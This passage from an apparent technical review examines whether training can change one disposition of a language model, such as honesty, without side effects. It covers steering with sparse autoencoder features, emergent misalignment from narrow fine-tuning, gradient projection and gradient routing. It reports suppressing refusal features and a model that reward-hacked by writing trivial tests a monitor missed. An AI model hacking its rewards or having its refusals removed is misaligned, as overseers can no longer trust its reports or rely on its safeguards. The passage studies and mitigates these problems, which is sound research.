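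Weight space also has room for far more orthogonal directions than activation space. A layer with 2,304 dimensions has at most 2,304 mutually orthogonal directions, but a matrix connecting two such layers can hold 2,304², or about 5.3 million, mutually orthogonal components. Honesty and deceptiveness could depend on orthogonal components even if those components write overlapping features. Strengthening one component would then not change the other's weights, though both could still affect the same readout when an input activates them together.

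The early demonstrations of parameter decomposition used small networks whose workings the researchers already knew. Keeping few components active is also a form of sparsity, so the method could merge components that usually act together, much as absorption merges entries. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into interpretable components, but *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a shift towards monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour. The reasons it gives are mostly urgent practical needs, so the shift is little evidence that such components don't exist.

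To compare the candidates directly, researchers could fine-tune one model on many narrow tasks and describe each weight change in terms of dictionary entries, neurons and weight components. The best candidate for a selectable unit would be the one that accounts for each weight change with the fewest parts and whose parts predict which other behaviours changed.

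## What else changes when one dictionary feature is steered

Steering is the most direct test of whether one dictionary feature can be changed in isolation. Researchers choose a feature, change its strength while the model runs, and record what else changes. The weights stay the same, so the effects end when the steering stops.

### The procedure and its measurements

The simplest method adds a multiple of the entry's direction $d_f$ to the activations at one layer, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha d_f$. Another method, clamping, fixes the entry's coefficient $z_f$ at a chosen value $\alpha$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps. The encoder computes all the coefficients, the researcher replaces $z_f$ with $\alpha$, and the decoder rebuilds the activations. The researcher then adds back whatever part of the original activations the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.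 Everything except the chosen entry cancels, which leaves

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f .$$

Clamping at 0 removes the entry. Clamping at 5 raises an entry by 5 where it was inactive but lowers it by 3 where it was already at 8. Clamping a feature to strengthen it can therefore weaken it on the tokens where it was strongest.

Either method moves the activations at the chosen layer along a single direction. This immediately changes features that overlap with that direction, and later layers can add further side effects.

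Shi and colleagues argue that a steering test should measure the effect on the target at several strengths, the loss of general ability, and the change in behaviours that should stay fixed. In one test they describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the prompts expressed a harmful purpose. Weakening a single refusal feature raised it to 93%. The test did not broadly check other behaviours, so it shows that the feature has a large effect on accuracy but not that weakening it leaves other behaviours unchanged.

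Damage can come from steering too hard as well as from overlap, even when the dictionary entries identify the right concept. Shi and colleagues also review work on image generators, in which researchers tried to erase a concept by multiplying its dictionary entries by a negative number. At the median setting, at least 44.7% of the edited activations had lengths outside the normal range, and a judge model found visible flaws in 43.1% to 61% of the images, compared with 1% to 2% for the unmodified generators. In one system, using the entries only to locate the affected parts of the image, and then replacing those parts, cut the rate of flawed images from 57% to 16.3%. Steering hard on the entries themselves had pushed the model into states that never occurred in its training.

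### Dictionary entries and other steering methods

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, compares methods for making a model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with any rating of 0 scores 0. The benchmark measures the target effect and general ability but not changes in other concepts.

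Shi and colleagues found that steering with dictionary entries worked badly, with an average score of 0.165 across two layers in each of two Gemma models. A direction computed by subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it scored 0.239, and a direction trained on labelled examples scored 0.543. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. With every method, stronger steering made the models follow instructions less well.

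Part of the problem was the choice of dictionary entries. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes entries that detect something in the input from entries that influence the output, and finds that few do both well. One entry in an early layer fired on the word "primary". Steering strongly along it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Steering along an entry in a later layer, whose direction promotes "hair", produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

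To find entries of the second kind, Arad and colleagues steered each one strongly on a neutral prompt and measured how much more likely its associated words became. They then repeated the benchmark on Gemma-2 9B, keeping only the entries that scored at least 0.1 on this test:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary entries, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary entries, repeated without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
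| Dictionary entries, repeated with the filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference of averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Direction trained on labelled examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter closed much of the gap at layer 20. At layer 31, about three quarters of the improvement came from repeating the benchmark, before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an inconsistent judge may explain why the repeat scored higher. The other methods' scores come from the original benchmark. The filter also drops every concept whose entry scores too low, so it would not help a developer steer honesty if it discarded the entry for honesty.

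Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the entries by matching them to tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to Stack Exchange posts. They kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each. These entries came close to LoRA's reference score but scored below prompting. This shows that some entries steer well when accurately labelled, but it is weaker evidence that a dictionary has a good entry for any concept chosen in advance.

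How much a filter helps also depends on the model. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a newer filter that uses both an entry's effects and the text that activates it. In Gemma-2 2B, this filter scored 23.2% better than no filter and 30.5% better than Arad and colleagues' filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the older filter did slightly worse in that model than no filter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the entries most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best method either, and that adding the entries into which a feature has split may help. Steering a group of entries could therefore be the best way to change a disposition.

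These results help to explain why entries labelled "deception" have been such unreliable controls, since an entry that recognises deception need not produce it.

### Predicting side effects in advance

Measuring the side effects of every entry in a large dictionary would be slow. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties that researchers can compute without steering. Duan used 300 entries from each of four models and added each entry's direction to the activations at the last token of a range of texts.

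Duan measured stability by comparing the change in the model's next-token scores on each text, $\Delta\ell_i$, with the average change $\overline{\Delta\ell}$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos\!\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right| .$$

A value of 1 means that steering always changes the scores along the same line. Duan measured collateral spread by counting the entries in a later layer's dictionary that changed by more than 0.05, then dividing that count by the size of the change in the next-token scores.

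The predictors included how often an entry fires, which entries fire with it, how strongly its direction directly affects next-token scores, and how crowded its direction is, measured as its average overlap with the nearest other directions in the dictionary. The crowding measure tests whether overlap predicts side effects.

In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the strongest predictor of how many later dictionary entries moved when one was steered (rank correlation 0.466). In Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1 8B, the best predictor of that number was the steered entry's direct effect on next-token scores (0.391 and 0.464). In Gemma-2 2B, the strongest result was a correlation of 0.350 between stability and the length of the entry's encoder weights. The raw count also rises when a direction has a stronger effect, so some of these correlations may reflect the strength of the effect more than how widely it spreads.

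Duan then fitted a combined prediction on some entries and used it to pick apparently clean and messy ones from the rest. For GPT-2 it used only the geometry of the dictionary, and for the other models every predictor except activation strength. On new texts, the two groups compared as follows:

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
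| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Both differences were statistically significant in GPT-2. In Pythia only the difference in stability was significant, and in Gemma and Llama only the difference in collateral spread was. In Llama, steering the entries that looked clean changed about a quarter fewer later entries for the same effect. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%.

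The predictors probably failed to carry over because the dictionaries differ. Those for GPT-2 and Pythia were the most crowded. Gemma's was much less crowded but had far more entries active together, and Llama's entries varied widely in their direct effect on the next-token scores. The study had only four combinations of model and dictionary, too few to separate the effects of the two. When Duan kept the Llama model but replaced its dictionary with one four times as large, prediction still worked, but the selected entries now improved stability instead of collateral spread. What makes an entry "clean" therefore depends at least partly on how researchers divided up the activations.

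A short calculation shows why overlap within one layer is an incomplete guide. If $\phi_j(h)$ is the strength of a later entry $j$ as a function of the earlier activations, a small push changes it by about

$$\alpha\, \nabla\phi_j(h) \cdot d_f .$$

The side effect on a later feature depends on how much the steered direction overlaps with the direction that feature is sensitive to, and this second direction changes with the text.

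Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found such variation in Gemma-2 2B. They removed each entry in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in next-token scores. Few entries had one consistent effect. Entries for facts, such as a city's country, usually changed the output in several directions. Entries involved in following a pattern in the prompt had widely scattered effects but still mattered a great deal. Removing nine of these entries cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other entries with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average.

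An inconsistent effect on words is not always a fault. An entry for copying should promote whichever word the model has to copy, and an entry for honesty should promote "yes" after some questions and "no" after others. Low stability could therefore be normal for a disposition. Collateral spread has a similar weakness, because it counts the later entries that must change for steering to alter the answer along with the unwanted changes.

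For dispositions, it is more useful to measure the behaviour itself. Braun (2025) did this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality and directions built from differences in average activations. Steering worked more reliably when the individual differences behind a direction pointed in similar directions. Braun concludes that one straight direction is a poor approximation for some behaviours. Different prompt styles also produced distinct directions that steered the same behaviour about equally well, so the side effects of one direction may not be inherent to the behaviour.

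### Sparse codes and dense codes

If dictionaries separate features, steering through sparse codes should disturb other features less than steering through dense ones. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) compares the two in a task where models write a path through a grid. A path could be short, safe (away from walls) or long.

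The researchers trained autoencoders on attention queries, the vectors a model uses to look up information from earlier tokens. One version had the usual penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero. The other penalised squared coefficients, which makes them small but leaves many nonzero. For each kind of path, the researchers averaged the codes of example answers to get a prototype $c_k$. They moved the code of a new answer step by step towards the target prototype and recorded how much its distance from the other two prototypes changed.

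The sparse codes drifted less than the dense codes in all three models and for every target. With the stronger of two penalties, the dense codes moved up to 4.9 times as much as the sparse codes relative to the other prototypes, although both reached the target about equally well.

This is good evidence that sparsity makes changes in the code more local, but some of the drift is built into the method. If $P_j$ is the estimated probability that the code belongs to class $j$, working out the gradient shows that each step moves the code along

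$$c_k - \sum_j P_j\, c_j .$$

The method moves towards the target and away from the current mixture of classes, which usually changes the distances to the other classes. The researchers measured drift in the codes, not in behaviour. Sparse codes had a smaller advantage in the paths themselves. Compared with the same method applied directly to the raw queries, they raised success rates by at most 1.5 percentage points and reduced invalid paths by 0.5 to 6.6 points.

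### Side effects on other safety behaviours

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurements of behavioural side effects. They steered three models to reduce bias, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported claims) or suppress refusal, and tested behaviours including sycophancy, reasoning, moral judgement and political views. Their five methods steered with directions computed from contrasting examples, not with dictionary features.

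They measured success as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that steering closed. For side effects, which they call entanglement, they took the root mean square change over the $n$ datasets outside the target:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2} .$$

This average can hide a serious change in one score. If one of ten scores moves by 0.30 and the others stay the same, the average is only 0.095.

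Every method had substantial side effects. Social behaviours such as sycophancy were affected most, worsening by up to 76%, and suppressing refusal lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right in some cases and 28% to the left in others. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on average, so a test of general ability alone would have missed most of the side effects.

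The side effects also varied with the method. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to make fewer unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the text in the prompt, while another increased them. If the two kinds of hallucination were inseparable inside the model, both methods should have had the same effect on contradictions. At least some of the entanglement therefore comes from the steering direction that researchers choose.

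Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation but did not test it. Their results would fit learned overlap as well as accidental overlap. They would also fit directions that mix several features, since a direction computed from the difference between two sets of prompts captures everything that distinguishes the sets.

Conditional steering applied only when the prompt's activations resembled those of the target prompts. For refusal, it worked as well as unrestricted steering, with far fewer side effects. It did worse for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary ones, so steering switched on when it should not have. Training has the same problem with honesty and deceptiveness, which often have the same triggers.

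*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that overlap causes side effects. Steering six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal changed how readily they refused harmful requests. In five of the models, the overlap between a trait's direction and the refusal direction accounted for most of the variation in this effect. Removing the overlapping part from the trait's direction reduced the change in refusal, as the formula for cancelling spillover predicts. The experiment shows that correcting a known overlap can reduce the side effects of steering, but it does not establish whether the overlap was accidental or learned.

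### Removing a cue with a group of entries

The clearest success with dictionary features came from removing a whole group of them. Shi and colleagues describe SHIFT, a method by Marks and colleagues for removing an unwanted cue from a classifier. The classifier used a language model's activations to predict a person's profession from text. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so it did badly on balanced data, where the two were unrelated.

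Marks and colleagues found the dictionary entries with the most influence on the classifier, 67 in Pythia-70M and 46 in Gemma-2 2B. A person read their descriptions and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, which came to 55 and 43. The table gives the accuracy on whichever group the classifier handled worst:

| Classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4% | 18.2% |
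| Same number of random entries removed | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| Chosen entries removed | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Chosen entries removed, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.9% | 93.1% |

Removing random entries barely changed accuracy, so the gain did not come merely from deleting entries. However, this may be because most of the random entries were inactive or had little influence on the classifier. Hoang and colleagues' control is a stricter test because it matched the random entries for activity.

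SHIFT shows that a person can separate two correlated properties by choosing dictionary entries, even if neither property has an entry of its own. This supports the idea that a group of entries can act as a unit. But the person knew which cue to look for, and the test measured one classifier, not the language model's other behaviour. Gender and profession are also easier to distinguish using short descriptions than honesty and tact would be.

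### Why clean steering would not prove clean training

Even if researchers found an honesty feature they could strengthen without changing anything else they measured, training the model to be honest could still have side effects. Researchers choose the direction of a steering change in advance, while training follows whatever direction reduces the error.

Suppose features 1 and 2 are orthogonal, so that steering along $w_1$ raises feature 1 without changing feature 2. Suppose also that each unit of feature 1 raises the score of the desired answer by 1, and each unit of feature 2 raises it by 0.5. The gradient then points along $w_1 + 0.5\,w_2$, so a plain training step raises feature 2 half as much as feature 1. This could happen if feature 1 were candour, feature 2 were a blunt tone, and the candid answers in the training data were also blunt. The side effect can occur whenever both features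 help to produce the trained answers, even if the features don't overlap.

Steering also acts at one site, whereas training can change weights in every layer. A steering test at layer 12 therefore cannot reveal spillover from changing weights in layer 5. Changed weights remain in use in every context, while a developer can switch steering off for particular prompts.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how far the two kinds of change can match. Consider a block of the network that receives $x$, computes some nonlinear features $F(x)$ from it, and outputs $x + WF(x)$. Changing the weights by $\delta W$ and steering the output with a matrix $M$ alter the output by

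$$\delta W\,F(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad M\,\big(x + WF(x)\big).$$

Training $W$ leaves the part $x$ unchanged, while steering acts on both parts together. The two methods can therefore produce different functions, even though small changes of each kind have similar mathematical forms. In Adila and colleagues' experiments, trained steering came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on the target tasks, on average, but the two methods may still differ in what else they change. The steering in these experiments also varied with the input, unlike the fixed vector in most tests of single entries.

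Training may avoid side effects that steering causes. Unlike a fixed steering vector, training can affect some inputs much more than others and correct side effects that its data penalise. A dictionary feature that steers badly may therefore still correspond to something that training can strengthen, provided the training data include tests of the other behaviours at risk.

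## Training one disposition while holding others steady

Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one harmful habit becomes harmful in general, is a useful test of whether training can avoid spillover. If researchers can teach the habit without causing the general harmfulness, the two are separable, and the usual spread comes from which of the possible solutions training reaches.

### A narrow solution that ordinary training abandons

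*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can learn to be misaligned in only one narrow domain, although ordinary training makes it misaligned more generally. Soligo and Turner describe the method in an earlier research update, *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*. They fine-tuned a 48-layer language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

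The first attempt to keep misalignment from spreading beyond medical advice added good advice from other fields to the training data. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Diluting the bad advice 1 to 12 stopped the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

Penalising changes outside medicine worked better. For each medical example, GPT-4o wrote a closely matched one in another field, such as finance. Training then minimised

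$$L_{\text{medical}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $L_{\text{medical}}$ is the usual error on the bad medical advice. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the matched examples have moved from those of the original model. With a large enough $\lambda$, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The method worked with two sizes of LoRA adapter and even with a single trained steering vector.

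A weaker penalty could give a false impression of success. Some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became misaligned when Soligo and Turner scaled up the fine-tuned parameters. These models had learned the general change, but too weakly to affect their answers.

To find out why ordinary training leads to the general solution, Soligo and Turner compared the two on efficiency and stability. For efficiency, they rescaled each set of trained parameters and recorded the training error at each size. The general solution reached a lower error, usually with smaller parameters. For stability, they mixed noise into the trained parameters $x$,

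$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y,$$

where $y$ is orthogonal to $x$ and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. The narrow solution deteriorated faster in all three setups. When they removed the KL penalty and continued training, the narrow models became generally misaligned.

A small linear calculation reproduces much of this pattern. Let $v$ be the change in the trained parameters. Suppose it raises the tendency to answer harmfully by $(s+m)\cdot v$ on medical questions and by $s \cdot v$ on general ones, where $s$ and $m$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The component of $v$ along $s$ affects both kinds of question, and the component along $m$ affects only medical ones.

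| Solution | $v$ | Length of $v$ | Effect on medical questions | Effect on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $(s+m)/2$ | 0.71 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Narrow | $m$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The narrow solution must be 41% longer to produce the same medical effect. It is also less stable, because noise orthogonal to $m$ can point along $s$ and change the medical answers, while noise orthogonal to $s+m$ cannot. The usual training error keeps falling as the model grows more confident, so without the penalty each further training step moves $v$ along $s+m$ and restores the general effect.

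The calculation does not explain why bad medical advice shares so much with other kinds of harm. In the discussion of *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy*, one of the researchers suggested that a model with a rule such as "misbehave only if the question is medical" will sometimes misapply it and incur a large error. Suppose a narrow model gives the trained answer a probability of 0.9 on nine questions out of ten but 0.01 on the tenth, which it fails to recognise as medical. Its average error is 0.56. A general model that gives the trained answer a probability of 0.7 every time has an average error of 0.36, despite a lower average probability.

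Isolation can therefore be possible even when ordinary training doesn't produce it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a learning-rate schedule that taught risky financial advice with less harm elsewhere. But efficiency and stability may not predict how other training will generalise. In slides for a talk on the work, Soligo and colleagues say they have no strong theoretical basis for their measures and have not tested them as predictors. They also evaluated the narrow model for general misalignment but not for other changes, such as becoming more sycophantic or less willing to admit uncertainty.

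### Gradient projection

A KL penalty discourages side effects, whereas gradient projection removes them from each update before the model takes the step. The developer chooses a behaviour to protect and computes $p$, the gradient of the model's error on examples of it. If $g$ is the gradient for the new task, the projected update is

$$u = g - \frac{g \cdot p}{|p|^2}\,p .$$

The weights then move by $-\eta u$. To protect several behaviours, the program builds a set of orthogonal unit vectors that spans all their gradients and subtracts the component of $g$ along each one. Subtracting the components along the original gradients one after another works only if those gradients are already orthogonal.

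For example, take a model with two weights, $g = (1, 2)$ and $p = (1, -1)$. Their dot product is −1, so a step that helps the new task harms the protected behaviour. Projection gives $u = (1,2) + 0.5\,(1,-1) = (1.5, 1.5)$, which is orthogonal to $p$. With a step size of 0.1, the predicted changes are:

| Update | Error on the new task | Error on the protected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.50 | +0.10 |
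| Projected | −0.45 | 0 |

Here the projected step keeps 90% of the progress on the new task. In general, it keeps a share of $1 - c^2$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of $g$ and $p$, so 19% remains at a similarity of −0.9 and none remains at −1.

In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) prove that projection removes the first-order effect on protected tasks. The remaining effect grows with the square of the distance moved. If the protected error in the example has a curvature of 1 in every direction, one projected step raises the error by about 0.02, but ten steps in the same direction raise it by 2.25. Ten unprojected steps would raise it by 3.5, so an outdated $p$ gives much less protection. Recomputing $p$ as the weights change would help, but it would take more computation.

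Strict projection also removes welcome side effects. If training for honesty would also make a model more cautious, projection keeps caution at its previous level. A looser rule alters an update only when the update would make a protected behaviour worse.

Singh and colleagues' method accepts, projects or discards each update based on its highest cosine similarity to a sample of stored gradients. This saves memory but weakens the guarantee against conflicting updates. If an update resembles one stored gradient but conflicts with another, the rule may accept it unchanged.

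They tested the method on small image classifiers that learned several tasks in turn. On five tasks with handwritten digits, the final accuracies were:

| Method | First task | Last task | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 91.0% | 75.7% |
| Always project | 99.9% | 42.7% | 68.0% |
| Selective projection | 93.6% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Penalise changes to important weights | 93.9% | 99.2% | 97.0% |

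Full projection preserved the first task almost perfectly but kept the network from learning the last one well. Selective projection was a better compromise, but it did far worse than penalizing changes to important weights. On another digit benchmark, selective projection scored slightly lower on average than training without protection.

Results in a larger model are more encouraging. *FOGO* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser that keeps a compressed memory of past update directions and reduces the parts of new updates that interfere with them. It also rebalances each update to stop a few strong directions from dominating. The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on ten kinds of question in turn. Total forgetting fell from 18.12 with the standard AdamW optimiser to 7.14 with FOGO, while average performance rose from 60.7 to 62.5.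 Muon, an optimiser that rebalances updates but has no memory of past directions, still had a forgetting score of 17.39, so the memory probably accounts for most of the reduction in forgetting.

The memory mattered less on a smaller test with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, where average forgetting was 15.5 points with Adam, 9.4 with Muon and 6.8 with FOGO.

Both projection studies measured retention only on the tasks in the sequence and didn't test whether the updates changed anything else. FOGO stores directions while the model learns each task, so it would have none for a disposition the model acquired before the storing began. To protect honesty, a developer would have to collect examples of it and compute the relevant gradients.

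How developers measure a behaviour matters as much as which behaviour they choose to protect. In experiments by Ruscio and colleagues on sentiment and news topics, three Pythia models trained on the second task never gave a correct answer to the first as their most likely next token. But among the permitted answers alone, the models still ranked the right one highest between 63% and 81% of the time. A developer who protected only this ranking could miss that the models had completely stopped giving correct answers.

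Adam's rescaling and momentum can also undo some of the protection, so a developer needs to project the update after Adam has applied both.

### Blocking or supplying a direction during fine-tuning

If developers know which internal direction carries an unwanted change, they can act on it during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the direction $w$ of an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains:

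$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w .$$

During training, developers remove the component of a layer's activations along a direction $w$. The later layers never receive that component, so changing it cannot reduce the training error, and plain gradient descent does not move the weights that write directly into this layer along $w$. Developers stop removing the component once training ends. The method covers only the directions they supply, and training might produce the same behaviour through other directions.

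Experiments with a related method suggest that this can happen. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalise changes in a chosen set of dictionary features. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after fine-tuning on bad financial advice, and looked for features that had changed. They kept 20 that could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned one. They then trained the original model again with an added penalty. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

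$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2,$$

where $z_k$ is the feature's strength in the model being trained. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two terms swap places.

Averaged over six kinds of training data, the penalty reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The models still learned the narrow harmful task, with a relative loss of 4.1%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The same 20 features worked for all six kinds of data, although Ustaomeroglu and Qu had found them using financial advice alone. Penalising random features had little or no effect. This is good evidence that a group of dictionary features can be a useful target for training, even if no single feature matches a disposition.

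When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, the protection weakened and misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so its return did not require changes to those layers. Replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's during generation eliminated the misalignment. A new search of that layer found more features that could control the misalignment, and adding them to the penalty kept it lower. The fixed list of features had apparently covered only some of the directions through which the layer could produce the behaviour.

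They measured general misalignment, coherence, refusals and performance on the narrow task, which covers more than the penalised features, but they did not test other dispositions broadly. They suggest reversing the penalty to encourage a desired behaviour. This would be closer to strengthening honesty, but their experiments only suppress an unwanted change.

Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025, does almost the opposite by adding the unwanted direction during training and no longer adding it afterwards. Researchers get this direction, called a persona vector, by subtracting a model's average activations under a helpful system prompt from those under an evil one. Suppose fitting the training examples requires a rise of 1 along this direction. If steering supplies $\alpha$ of that rise, the weights need to supply only $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$, training no longer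 pushes the weights along this direction, and above 1 it pushes them the other way.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this independently on Qwen2.5-7B. They also tried mixing in ordinary questions and answers, equal to 5% of the training data. They chose examples that an aligned model predicted much better than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

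| Harmful training data | Questions tested | No defence | Preventative steering | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | General | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Code | Same field | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | General | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Legal | Same field | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | General | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Medical | Same field | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | General | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
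| Security | Same field | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

Preventative steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%, but it isolated the trained behaviour well only for code. In the other fields, the models also learned much less of that behaviour. One explanation is that bad legal advice depends heavily on the evil direction and so fades when the steering stops, while insecure code depends on that direction much less.

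The selected examples reduced general misalignment by 94.3% and left the narrow habit almost intact. This supports the view that training can correct side effects if the training data include tests for them. Soligo and Turner found that large amounts of good advice failed to stop the spread, which is harder to reconcile with this view. However, the two teams used different models and data, and Soligo and Turner were trying to eliminate general misalignment completely. Most of Kaczér and colleagues' figures come from single runs, and *An Emergent Mirage* found that emergent misalignment is highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

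Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether the defences interfered with harmless learning. A KL penalty stopped the model from learning arithmetic with redefined symbols, which it otherwise answered correctly 30% to 38% of the time. Here they computed the penalty on the training examples, so it opposed the change the task required. Preventative steering caused no such problem, and it raised the score on questions in Faroese from 41.6% to 48.8%.

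Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. Ordinary training raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%. With weak preventative steering, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with stronger steering it fell to 38%. The model may have been learning to solve problems while steered, a state it would no longer be in after training. These tests went beyond the evil trait, but they measured what the model could learn, not whether dispositions such as honesty or sycophancy changed.

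### Gradient routing and its successors

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives an unwanted capability or behaviour its own set of weights. Developers update those weights with training examples of the capability or behaviour, then later remove the weights. Unlike projection, gradient routing controls where the model stores what it learns.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each layer, they reserve a small group of neurons and one attention head for the target subject. On examples labelled with that subject, they set the gradients of all other weights to zero. On some of the remaining examples, they switch off the reserved weights so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled examples update all the weights.

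The labels don't have to be perfect, because once the reserved weights represent a subject, unlabelled examples of that subject mostly update those weights too. In a 64-million-parameter model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as it would have learned from ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest model compared was still very small.

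Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and measured the effect on other subjects. General knowledge declined slightly, about as much as if the model had been trained with 5% less computation. In medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model did worse than one trained without biology articles, but better than one trained without articles on biology or any of those three fields. Measuring related and unrelated subjects separately would also suit tests of dispositions, where side effects are also most likely among closely related ones.

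*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to reward hacking, a behaviour in which a model earns a high score without properly doing its task. The method confines the hacking to a removable adapter. With the adapter in place, one model hacked by writing trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts. Removing the adapter cut all types of hacking to nearly zero, while performance on the intended tasks remained better than before training. Penalising or discarding hacks caught by a monitor left high rates of hacking that the monitor could not detect. Routing therefore reduced behaviour that the monitor missed, although that behaviour was still hacking and not a different disposition.

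*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective gradient masking to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. Hazardous examples update designated experts, and general examples update the original ones. Both kinds of example update the routers that choose between experts, so the two sets of weights are not fully separated.

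In principle, developers could train honesty into its own adapter and then adjust that adapter's strength. Honesty would then have its own weights, but the adapter would still change activations that the whole model shares, so it could strengthen overlapping features along with the intended ones.

### Preference training through dictionary features

Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and can strengthen whatever features distinguish them. To make those features visible, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, kept the model's weights fixed and trained an adapter that selects which dictionary features to raise or lower for each token at one layer. They used two Gemma-2 models and sorted the features by their written descriptions into "style" (such as formatting and punctuation), "alignment" (such as ethics, safety and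 honesty) and other categories.

| | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of active features related to style | +155% | +256% |
| Change in the share related to alignment | −44% | −54% |
| Training error with all adjustments | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Training error without alignment adjustments | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Training error without style adjustments | 5.12 | 3.21 |

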